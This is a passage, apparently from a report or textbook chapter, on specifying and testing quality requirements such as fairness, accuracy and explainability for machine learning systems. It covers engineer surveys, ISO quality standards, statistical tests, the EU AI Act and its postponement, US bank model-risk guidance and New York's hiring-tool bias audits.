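| Justifiability | 3.17 | 3.89 | 4.13 |
| Explainability | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.13 |
| Transparency | 3.33 | 3.22 | 4.38 |
| Fairness | 3.67 | 3.11 | 4.38 |

Industry and academia had the same top three requirements, which were accuracy, reliability and integrity. The survey defined integrity as keeping data real, accurate and safe from unauthorised changes. They differed over fairness, which industrial respondents rated lowest of all 25 requirements and none of them called very important. People who worked in both settings rated fairness above accuracy. Habibullah and colleagues suggest that the result may depend on the industry, since a carmaker may worry more about safety than about fairness, but they did not ask respondents which industry they worked in.

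Industry also valued justifiability, the ability to show that an output is right or reasonable, more than explainability, which the survey defined as explaining a system's internal mechanics. This preference makes sense for a company that has to defend its decisions to customers. A bank, for example, can often show that a rejection was reasonable without describing how the model combined the inputs.

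The survey's definitions limit what some of the ratings show. It defined a trusted system as one that people rely on to enforce a security policy, so the trust ratings give little evidence of how much engineers care whether users trust a model. It defined fairness as operating "in a fair and unbiased manner", which leaves each respondent to decide what is fair. The survey listed reliability and fault tolerance but not robustness.

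The sample was also small, and the researchers found most participants through their own contacts and social media. Half of the 30 survey respondents and six of the ten interviewees worked in Sweden. In a group of about ten people, one person changing an answer from 1 to 5 moves the average by 0.4 points, and industry and academia differed by only 0.56 on fairness. Several interviewees had never heard of non-functional requirements, and the researchers showed them a version of McCall's quality hierarchy from the 1970s, which may have steered their answers. The survey closed before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show what engineers who build on language models want today. It is reasonable evidence that accuracy and reliability mattered a great deal to these engineers and that they disagreed about fairness, but poor evidence for the exact order of the other requirements.

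### What engineers struggle to measure

The answers about measurement were more consistent. Of 29 respondents, 22 had trouble defining non-functional requirements in at least some of their projects. Nineteen of 25 agreed that they lacked baselines to measure against, and 25 of 27 agreed that measurement depends on the context. Twenty of 26 saw customers' lack of awareness as a problem, which is serious because customers who don't know they can specify fairness won't ask for it. One interviewee, a safety expert in the vehicle industry, used tests to decide whether a system was safe but knew of no measure of safety for machine learning.

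Researchers have not focused on the same requirements as industry. De Martino and Palomba (2023), in *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 69 studies and found 30 requirements. Accuracy appeared in 53 studies, robustness in 36, security and performance (here meaning speed) in 24 each, and fairness in 19. Transparency appeared in four and accountability in three. Reliability, which shared first place in industry, appeared in seven, although some of the work on robustness probably covers the same concern. Finance was among the least common environments in the studies.

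De Martino and Palomba's search for terms like "non-functional requirements" returned 2,571 results, but these contained only five of the 69 studies they finally included. They found most of the others by screening the papers of leading conferences and journals and following references. Researchers who work on fairness or robustness mostly don't describe their subject as a requirement, so an engineer who searches for requirements terms will miss most of their work.

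In *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems*, Habibullah (2025) interviewed groups of experts from the car industry and found that they still lacked systematic ways to handle data quality, cooperation between companies, and trade-offs between qualities. He concludes that neither industry nor research has well-structured solutions for managing these requirements.

Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, find that many properties related to accuracy have universally agreed metrics, but newer ones such as explainability do not. One reason is that the newer properties depend on the user. Two doctors can read the same explanation of a diagnosis and disagree about whether it is acceptable, even though the diagnosis itself is either right or wrong.

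Engineers do not agree on what an explanation is. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions from requirements research. Under the strictest, an explanation must make any representative member of a target group understand the matter. Another requires only that it contribute to understanding, and the paper's own definition adopts this wording. A requirement based on the strict version would fail if one typical customer remained confused, while almost any relevant sentence would satisfy the loose one. The paper's definition is still useful as a checklist of what to specify: what the system has to explain, to whom, in what context and for what goal. For the loan model, the result might be "After reading the rejection letter, at least 80% of rejected applicants in a trial shall correctly name the fact that counted most against them." The percentage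 makes this requirement testable, but none of the four definitions includes one.

### Where quality standards put trust and fairness

Engineers can start from a quality model, a standard list of characteristics arranged in a hierarchy. The best known is ISO/IEC 25010. Its 2011 edition contained two hierarchies, one for the product and one for quality in use, meaning what happens when particular people use the product for a particular purpose. Trust was in the second, as one of four parts of user satisfaction, alongside usefulness, pleasure and comfort. The standard defined trust as an attitude, a stakeholder's confidence that the product will behave as intended, and did not list trustworthiness.

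In 2023 the standards bodies split the model in two. ISO/IEC 25010 kept product quality, added safety as a ninth characteristic and renamed usability "interaction capability". A new standard, ISO/IEC 25019, took over quality in use and reorganised it into beneficialness, freedom from risk and acceptability. Trustworthiness now appears under acceptability, next to experience and compliance. The new name is closer to the vocabulary of the AI frameworks, but for NIST trustworthiness combines all the characteristics, while in ISO/IEC 25019 it is one part of whether people find a system acceptable.

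Habibullah and colleagues consider ISO/IEC 25010 impossible to apply directly to machine learning, because definitions, scopes and measurements differ from those of ordinary software. ISO/IEC 25059, also from 2023, adapts the model to AI and allows for the fact that a learned system will not be correct in every case. It extends the product characteristics with robustness, transparency, user controllability, the system's ability to adapt its functions, and intervenability, which is an operator's ability to step in to prevent harm. It also adds transparency and the mitigation of societal and ethical risks to quality in use. It follows the 2011 structure, so trust is still part of satisfaction.

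ISO/IEC 25059 has no separate entry for fairness but mentions it as one of the issues under societal and ethical risks. De Martino and Palomba, who used ISO/IEC 25010 to help name their categories, put fairness under "sustainability", together with cost and energy consumption, and gave accuracy its own category. Trust is not among their 30 requirements. An engineer using any of these lists may therefore overlook fairness or look for it in the wrong place.

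### A requirement that someone can test

A testable requirement has to contain six things: the property, the part of the system it applies to, the metric, the threshold, the test data, and what happens if the system fails. For fairness in the loan model, a bank could write:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Applicants who would repay face the same risk of wrongful rejection in groups A and B |
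| Scope | The model together with the approval cutoff that the bank uses |
| Metric | The difference between the two groups' false positive rates |
| Threshold | At most 3 percentage points in either direction, with 95% confidence |
| Test data | Loans from the past two years that borrowers repaid, none of them used in training |
| Action on failure | The head of credit risk blocks the release until a repaired model passes on fresh data |

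Each entry closes a loophole. Without the scope, the developers could test the model at one cutoff and the bank could use another, with different error rates. The developers could also adjust the model until it happened to pass on the old test set if fresh data weren't required.

The words "with 95% confidence" do more work than they seem to. A test uses a sample of cases, so the gap it finds will differ from the true gap by chance. For two groups with error rates e₁ and e₂ and sample sizes n₁ and n₂, the 95% margin on the difference is

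1.96 × √( e₁(1 − e₁)/n₁ + e₂(1 − e₂)/n₂ )

With 1,000 repaid loans in each group and error rates of about 10%, this is 1.96 × √(0.00009 + 0.00009), or about 2.6 percentage points. The test then has three possible outcomes:

| Gap found in the test | 95% interval for the true gap | Is the 3-point limit met? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | −2.3 to 2.9 | Yes |
| 2 points | −0.6 to 4.6 | Undecided |
| 5 points | 2.4 to 7.6 | Undecided |
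| 6 points | 3.4 to 8.6 | No |

The test verifies the requirement only if the measured gap is below about 0.4 points, and refutes it only if the gap is above about 5.6 points. A bank that releases the model unless a test proves it unfair could release one with a measured gap of 5 points, while a regulator who wants proof of fairness would block one with a measured gap of half a point. Both could claim to apply the same 3-point limit, so the requirement has to specify who carries the burden of proof. The wording in the table puts it on the bank.

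That wording is hard to satisfy with so few cases. Even if the true gap were zero, a test with 1,000 loans per group would verify the limit only about 22% of the time. With 5,000 per group, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points, so a model with no gap would pass almost every time and one with a true gap of 1 point would pass about nine times in ten. Small groups are the main difficulty. With 800 cases from group A and 200 from group B, as in the first loan example, the margin is 4.6 points, so even identical error rates could not verify a 3-point limit. The bank would have to collect more data, accept a wider limit or settle for less confidence, and it should make that choice before it sees the results.

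The test data have a fault that a larger sample would not fix, because a bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to. The records omit the reliable applicants whom an earlier model or loan officer rejected, the people the requirement is meant to protect. The bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and absorb the losses. If that is too expensive, it should record the fault next to the requirement.

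The loan model could pass the test even if the requirement were wrong. Adel and colleagues use the usual distinction between verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. For the loan model, validation includes asking applicants and regulators whether a 3-point gap in wrongful rejections is acceptable.

### Properties as demands for stability

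A system usually has to meet several such requirements at once, and they can conflict with each other as well as with accuracy. Habibullah and colleagues give the example of safety and speed in a car. Several models voting together may recognise obstacles more safely than one, but the car has to wait for all of them.

Most lists of trade-offs describe each pair separately. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a single explanation. They describe each property as a demand that a model's behaviour stay the same under a particular kind of change:

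- Fairness demands stability when a person's protected attribute, such as sex or age group, changes.
- Robustness demands stability when the environment changes, for example from one hospital to another.
- Privacy demands stability when one person's record enters or leaves the training data.
- Explainability demands stability when irrelevant facts change, and a predictable response when relevant ones do.

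A model can be accurate on familiar data without being stable, because any pattern that predicts the outcome can improve its accuracy, including patterns that involve a protected attribute or one hospital's equipment. Requiring stability can conflict with another goal by forcing the model to ignore information needed for that goal. For example, if age affects both a patient's real health and the kind of insurance she has, a model that ignores everything related to age also loses the medical information.

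The proposed remedy is to work out which factors cause which and require stability only along the causal paths that should not matter. Binkyte's team illustrate this with an invented hospital model that predicts whether a patient will return within 30 days. Age influences the outcome through laboratory results, which the team treat as legitimate, and through the type of insurance, which they treat as an unfair stand-in for age. It also influences the outcome directly, which they treat as unfair too. The hospital influences the outcome through real differences in policy, while its equipment leaves marks in the data that do not affect the patient.

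The team generated 6,000 artificial patients from three hospitals and compared five methods. The first was ordinary training on all the features except the hospital's identity. The second added random noise to every feature for privacy, but this lowered accuracy, and an attacker could still work out a patient's insurance type. The third pushed the model to give both age groups the same average prediction. The model nearly stopped using insurance, but it also lost some of the legitimate laboratory information and relied more on the marks from the equipment.

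The fourth method used only partial knowledge of the causes, trained on data from additional simulated hospitals, and performed best on the held-out hospital. The fifth used the full causal diagram to choose its inputs (the laboratory results and the hospital) and performed best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability.

This shows that an apparent conflict can disappear when the developer knows the causes. It is weak evidence that it will do so in practice, and the team openly list most of the reasons:

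- The fifth method had the true diagram because the researchers had invented the world it described. In a real hospital, experts would have to guess the diagram or infer it from data, and a wrong diagram could remove useful information or leave an unfair route open.
- The explainability score measured how far predictions depended on approved features, and this method used no others, so it scored 100% automatically.
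- Fairness and privacy both depended on the insurance type, so removing one input improved both.
- Only the fifth method received the hospital's identity as an input, which may account for some of its accuracy.
- The team tried a single invented world with one set of numbers.

The causal diagram also cannot show which routes are unfair. Someone has to judge that insurance is an unacceptable stand-in for age and that laboratory results are acceptable. Binkyte and colleagues accept this, and see it as an advantage that the diagram makes the judgement explicit. This is a fair point, since a rejected patient or a regulator can dispute an arrow in a diagram more easily than a weight in a network.

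Some conflicts will remain whatever the diagram looks like. The theorems about COMPAS hold for any imperfect score when base rates differ, even one that uses only legitimate causes. A causal analysis might help a court decide which gap is more defensible, but it could not remove both. For an engineer, the idea of stability is probably most useful for finding conflicts early. Two requirements are likely to conflict if meeting one means ignoring information that is necessary to meet the other, and a team can check for this before it trains anything.

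### A five-step method

Habibullah and colleagues designed their 2024 framework to take a team from a vague wish for quality to individual requirements:

1. Select the types of requirement that matter for this system and rank them.
2. Define each type for this system, and decide which parts of the system it applies to.
3. Identify conflicts between the types and find a balance.
4. List the measurements, with their equations.
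5. Write each specific requirement on a standard form.

The form has twelve fields, including the reason for the requirement, its importance, scope and target, the requirements it conflicts with, and the person responsible. Naming that person adds a little accountability, and recording conflicts makes it harder for the team to forget a trade-off it has settled.

However, the form has no field for test data or for what happens on failure. The filled-in example requires a car's lane detection model to reach an F-score of 99.99999%. The F-score combines the share of the model's detections that are right with the share of real lanes that it finds. If the target allows roughly one error in ten million cases, a tester would need about 30 million cases without a single error to be 95% confident that the model meets it. Filling in a field for test data would have forced the writer to notice this.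 Another example, from the list of measurements, calls for improvements when the average time between failures rises above a threshold. It should call for them when the time falls below the threshold, since a longer time between failures is better.

The evidence for the framework is thin so far. In autumn 2023 the researchers presented it to five practitioners, three of them from the car industry, in interviews of about an hour. All five saw a need for it and none wanted to remove a step, but three found it too time-consuming to fill in the form for every requirement. Nobody had used it on a real project, so the interviews don't show whether it leads to better systems. Habibullah's 2025 thesis still cites practitioner interviews as the framework's evaluation. The thesis does report a test of a narrower tool, a set of maintainability measures, on ten open-source projects.

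The work of filling in the twelve-field form may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because a team could use the form only for the few requirements whose failure would do serious harm, and not for something like a film recommender's accuracy target.

### Starting from failures

The five steps assume that a team can think of its requirements in advance. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, doubt that this is possible for a system that learns, and propose a framework called REAL that uses failures to find the missing ones. It builds on a standard formula of requirements engineering:

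D, S ⊨ R

D stands for assumptions about the world, S for the specification of the system and R for the requirements. The formula means that if the assumptions are true and the system meets its specification, the requirements will hold. For an automatic braking system, R might be that the car does not hit pedestrians, and D might include the assumption that pedestrians are visible. In a learned system, S also covers the training data and the model, so nobody can tell what the system will do by reading S.

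A team that follows REAL searches for realistic situations in which the requirement fails, groups the failures by cause and then decides what to change. It can change the data, the model or the software around the model. It can also make the requirement more precise or narrow the assumptions about where the system will operate. The team then repeats the search.

The researchers tried this on a simulated car with a camera-based pedestrian detector. The detector consistently missed children, and in the scenarios that the team then used to compare repairs, the car hit the child every time. They tried several repairs:

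| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger detection model | Detection score up from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled images of children | No collisions in normal weather in the scenarios that had failed |
| Further training on 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children in 2 of 25 runs |

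The first row shows a conflict that testing the model alone would have missed. The larger model was more accurate, but it took 7.2 milliseconds per image instead of 5.6, and the team blame this delay for the late braking. That explanation is doubtful unless the delay builds up over many images, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in 1.6 milliseconds. But the result still supports placing the main safety requirement on the whole system, since the more accurate model did not prevent the collisions.

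In the last row, by contrast, the detector stayed the same, and a change to the software around it prevented most of the collisions. An engineer who had written the requirement only for the model would not have considered this repair. However, a car that brakes at 30% confidence will sometimes brake unnecessarily, which conflicts with the goal of a smooth ride.

REAL has been tested more concretely than the five-step framework, but only on one simplified braking system in one simulator. Two collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a true collision rate from about 1% to 26%. Bennaceur and colleagues also point out that the experiment does not separate the effect of REAL from that of the repairs, which are standard techniques. To find out whether REAL helps, someone would have to compare teams that use it with teams that don't.

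Narrowing the assumptions needs particular care. After failures in fog, a team can improve the detector or declare that the car is not meant for fog. The declaration makes the formula true again but makes no one safer unless something stops the car from driving in fog. Bennaceur's team treated extreme fog as outside the system's domain but counted failures in 50% fog as real, because drivers can expect to meet it. A company under pressure to release a product might set the limit elsewhere, so someone other than the developers should approve any change to the assumptions.

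## The requirements enter European and American law (from 2021)

A company can loosen its own limit on unequal error rates before a release, and outsiders may never find out, but a law can take away that option. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would make much of the voluntary guidance on trustworthy AI compulsory for some systems, and at the end of that year New York City adopted a narrower law on hiring software. The EU's Act entered into force in August 2024. American bank supervisors had asked for more than accurate predictions since 2011, though mainly to protect the banks.

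### What Articles 9 to 15 require

The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because the safety of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, depends on them. Others are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III to the Act, such as hiring, marking exams, or assessing whether someone will repay a loan or commit another crime. The loan model in the earlier examples would be high-risk, and a program like COMPAS most likely would be too.

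Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that buys a loan model and uses it is a deployer and has fewer duties. The provider has to meet seven requirements:

| Article | What the provider has to do | Main property |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Find foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat this throughout the system's life | Safety |
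| 10: data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for and correct bias in them | Fairness |
| 11: technical documentation | Describe the design, data and tests in a file that authorities can inspect | Accountability |
| 12: record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Accountability |
| 13: transparency | Give deployers instructions that let them interpret the outputs, including the system's accuracy and known limits | Transparency |
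| 14: human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it | Human control |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of all three and keep it | Accuracy and robustness |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the last of the seven articles that set requirements for high-risk systems, covers accuracy together with robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions adversarial examples by name, about a decade after Szegedy's team described them, as well as attacks that tamper with training data.

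The Act has no separate article on fairness. The closest is Article 10, which deals mostly with data rather than predictions. A provider could follow it carefully and still produce a model whose error rate is 5% in one group and 30% in another. The provider would then have to treat the difference as a risk under Article 9 and, where appropriate, report performance for specific groups under Article 13. But the Act does not specify a fairness criterion or a maximum gap.

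Under Article 13, the bank receives the instructions as the deployer, but the rejected applicant does not. Article 86 lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role. It does not specify how to check that the explanation is faithful to what the model computed.

Article 14 has a similar gap. A provider might add a screen that shows the model's workings and present it as support for human oversight. The experiment with apartment prices suggests that such a screen can make oversight worse, so a trial with real loan officers would be much better evidence that oversight works.

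### What "appropriate" leaves open

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, but these also need only be appropriate to the system's purpose. Like the NIST framework, the Act covers too many uses for a single threshold to suit them all.

The Act therefore supplies only part of a testable requirement. It names the property and sets penalties for breaches of these duties of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The provider still has to supply the metric, the threshold and the test data. For most purposes in Annex III, the provider also assesses its own compliance, as it would have under the 2021 proposal that Laux and colleagues criticised. Outside assessors mainly assess biometric systems such as face recognition.

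The declared figures are still useful. If one provider states in its instructions that its model is 85% accurate and a rival states 92%, a buyer can ask both how they measured accuracy.

A bank can't test for bias by comparing error rates between ethnic groups unless it knows who belongs to which group, and EU data protection law generally forbids processing such data. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, and a 2026 amendment extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. Under the new Article 4a, providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

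These conditions protect applicants' privacy but make fairness harder to monitor. A lender that deletes the data after correcting a gap would have to collect them again to check whether the gap had returned. The ban on access by other parties could also make an independent audit difficult.

### How a standard gains legal force

The EU expects technical standards to fill in much of what the Act leaves open. Since 1985 it has often limited product laws to essential requirements and left the details to standards bodies. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

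1. The Commission asks one or more of the three recognised European bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for a standard.
2. Their experts draft it, and Commission officials may attend as observers.
3. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and its own request.
4. If the text is satisfactory, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

A standard that has passed through all four steps is a harmonised standard, and following it creates a presumption of conformity. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, as the European Commission notes in its revised request for AI standards. If a cited standard described how to test robustness, a provider that followed it could expect an inspector to accept its system as robust unless there was contrary evidence. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that used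 its own method would have to show that the method was good enough, and would take on more work and more legal risk.

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent it a request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the first deadline was April 2025. The committee missed it, and in June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August. The committee missed that deadline too.

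EN 18286 is the first standard to support the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities a company uses to control its own work. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, lists the standard as adopted on 12 July 2026 and legally effective from 14 October, after the Commission had cited it.

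*EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, links the standard to Article 17, which is not among the seven articles in the table. Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system. By late October 2026, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard under the Act, so no provider could yet rely on a harmonised standard for accuracy, robustness, bias, logging or oversight. Even a company with excellent procedures can produce a poor model, although the procedures make it more likely to notice the faults.

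### How a principle becomes a clause

One of the missing standards is the "AI trustworthiness framework", or prEN 18229, where "pr" marks a draft. Its first part was originally meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, according to an older entry at ISS, Serbia's standards institute. The committee has since divided this material, and Part 1 now covers only logging. Human oversight is now Part 3, which is open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by DIN, the German standards body.

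The logging part, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment in May 2026. Its wording can be traced back to a broad principle:

| Text | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| EU ethics guidelines (2019) | The decisions of an AI system should be traceable |
| Article 12 of the AI Act | A high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| Definition of traceability in the draft | The logs are enough to reconstruct how the system was working, so that an authority or the provider can check that it matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose |
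| Main duty in the draft | The provider decides how much traceability the purpose calls for and evaluates the dangerous situations it has identified |
| First rule that follows from this evaluation | If a possible harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and establish its cause |

Each row gives an inspector more to check than the one before. "Traceable" alone is vague, but under the draft an inspector could pick a past decision and ask the provider to reconstruct it.

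The draft also defines its terms broadly. An event is any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that fails to happen, such as a nightly data update that never arrives. A provider may have to log changes in the accuracy of predictions, the quality of the data or the system's security. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights even if the person affected doesn't know about it, as when an applicant never learns that a model discriminated against her.

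The rule on retention could make a large difference. The Act itself generally sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs. Suppose a newspaper reports two years after an applicant's rejection that the lender's model had treated people like her unfairly. If the lender kept logs for only six months, nobody could use them to reconstruct her case. Under the draft, a provider that considers such a harm irreversible would have to plan for much longer retention. (Banks often have to keep records for longer anyway under financial law.)

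The clause gives the provider and a rejected applicant a specific question to dispute, but the provider still has to judge whether the harm is irreversible. The provider might argue that the applicant can apply again, and she might answer that she has already lost the house she wanted to buy.

For the loan model, a complete requirement might read, "For any rejection in the past five years, the lender shall be able, within ten working days, to produce the inputs, model version, score and cutoff, and to obtain the same score again." An engineer can build a system that meets this requirement, and an auditor can test it on 50 past rejections. The draft does not specify the five years or the ten days, so someone at the lender would have to choose and defend them.

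Keeping logs longer also means storing more personal data, and the draft has a separate clause on protecting logs and privacy. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other features, the draft also requires logs to record the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who reviewed the results. Like the zero-knowledge proofs, a log can show that the lender used its approved model, but not that the decision was right.

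### Who writes the standards

Deciding which harms are irreversible is partly political, and critics object that private committees make such decisions. Euronews (2025) reported a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Of the 143 members of JTC 21, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Civil society accounted for 9%. Microsoft and IBM had four representatives each.

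The same group complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that the EU's highest court treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the public should be able to see who writes them and read the minutes. The Commission answered that standard-setting is a private activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials were registered as observers without a vote, and it could check whether a standard met the law's requirements but not interfere in its technical content. It also said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

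The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways to make the procedure more open.

The membership figures do not prove that companies have weakened the drafts. Companies employ many of the engineers who know how to log or test a model, and a committee without those engineers would probably write requirements that nobody could meet. The objection about openness is harder to answer. Specialists can reasonably make technical choices such as the format of a log, but a rejected loan applicant has as much interest as the lender in how long the log is kept, and she can't easily find out who argued for which period.

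### The high-risk duties move to 2027 and 2028

The duties in Articles 9 to 15 were due to apply to the purposes in Annex III from 2 August 2026. Hardly any of the standards existed by then. The EU postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

Sources disagree about when the Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026. The regulation itself dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June, and the published text of the position (European Parliament, 2026) confirms the 16 June date. "May" is therefore probably a mistake for "June". The regulation was signed on 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun.

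| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes in Annex III, such as lending and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety-related parts of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The case for the delay is mostly practical. According to the regulation's preamble, standards were late and countries were slow to appoint national authorities, which made compliance more expensive than expected. Without standards, each provider would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, and authorities in different countries might have judged the same system differently. A company could have spent heavily on a logging system in 2026 and then had to rebuild it when the standard came out.

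Critics replied that people would go without protection in the meantime. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing central duties, and civil liberties groups described the wider package of changes as a retreat from digital rights. Providers had also known the general content of the duties since 2024, and a lender could compare its error rates across groups or keep records of its decisions without a European standard.

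A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin generally doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. According to the preamble on EUR-Lex, a provider that lawfully sells a single unit before that date can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. The postponement therefore gave providers of hiring and lending software 16 more months to release systems that may stay exempt for years.

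The exemption could also discourage repairs. A model trained before a recession may need a new design afterwards, but a significant change would bring the system fully under the Act. A provider might therefore leave a deteriorating model as it is to avoid the cost of compliance. How often this happens will depend largely on whether ordinary retraining on new data counts as a change of design.

The extra time may not be enough for the standards. CEN expects to publish the logging standard on 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation in the Official Journal. If the logging standard takes as long, providers will have it by the beginning of September 2027, three months before the duties apply to them. The Commission had proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with a latest possible date, but the final law fixes the dates. Companies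 therefore know when the duties start, and slow drafting will not automatically postpone them.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some of the requirements for products whose own safety laws already provide equal protection, and most rules for AI in machinery will move into the machinery law. A system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act now also counts as meeting the matching part of Article 15. These changes avoid duplicate testing. The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers now have to support their staff's knowledge of AI instead of ensuring a sufficient level of it.

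### American banks and the risk of a wrong model

US bank supervisors were concerned with financial safety, since a bank can lose a lot of money if it relies on a faulty model to price loans or estimate its losses. In April 2011, two years before the first adversarial images, the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, a letter on managing this risk. The letter asked banks to examine a model's assumptions and limits as well as its results, and to have people other than its developers challenge it. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued as SR 26-2.

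The attached text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the three main ways of checking a model:

- Conceptual soundness concerns whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense. For models whose theory is hard to assess, the guidance suggests measures of interpretability or comparison with other models.
- Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened later.
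- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

Only the second is a test of accuracy in the usual sense. The first could have exposed the model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow, and the third deals with distribution shift. The guidance also mentions testing on data from a later period, as Breiman did with his ozone forecasts. It warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can still be very risky if people misuse it, which was the problem with using the pneumonia model to decide whom to admit.

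The guidance also keeps the idea of "effective challenge". The people who criticise a model need enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A bank that buys a model from a supplier that keeps the code secret should still try to understand the design and should compare the predictions with real outcomes.

The 2026 text is weak as a requirement, however. It states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law (KPMG, 2026). The guidance is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, although KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about them.

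It also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and it does not discuss fairness. A loan model that wrongly rejects many reliable applicants from a small group may carry little risk under this definition, because the rejections may cost the bank very little. Other US laws cover discrimination in lending and have required lenders since the 1970s to give rejected applicants specific reasons. A bank could therefore document its model's financial risk thoroughly and still lose a discrimination case over the same model.

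The European and American texts call for many of the same activities, including documentation, testing and monitoring. But Article 9 starts from risks to people's health, safety and rights, while the bank guidance starts from losses to the institution.

### New York's bias audits

Neither text offers much evidence yet on whether legal requirements change what companies do. New York City's Local Law 144 offers some, because the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or classifies job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

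The audit compares how often the tool favours each group, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selects. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's rate ÷ rate of the group with the highest rate

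This measures demographic parity. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might then face a lawsuit under older discrimination laws. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, and it doesn't test whether the tool picks good employees.

The use of the median can hide a large difference. Suppose a tool scores 600 men and 400 women, and the employer interviews only the 50 people with the highest scores:

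| | Men (of 600) | Women (of 400) | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score | 310 (51.7%) | 190 (47.5%) | 0.92 |
| In the top 50 | 40 (6.7%) | 10 (2.5%) | 0.38 |

The published figure would be 0.92, above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule of thumb, even though a woman's chance of an interview would be less than 40% of a man's.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check what 391 employers had published, searching as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of a tool, so fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit.

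The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their tool did not "substantially" assist their decisions, a judgment the law largely leaves to employers. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish could be anywhere from about 5%, if the law covered all 391, to 100%, if it covered only the 18 that published. Nobody outside the companies can tell where in that range the true rate lies, and the paper's title refers to this uncertainty.

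Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups roughly equally, but employers with bad results also had good reasons to stop using the tool, or to conclude that the law did not apply to them, before publishing anything. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general. The study does support the narrower conclusion that applicants in New York could rarely use the law to learn anything about the software that evaluated them.

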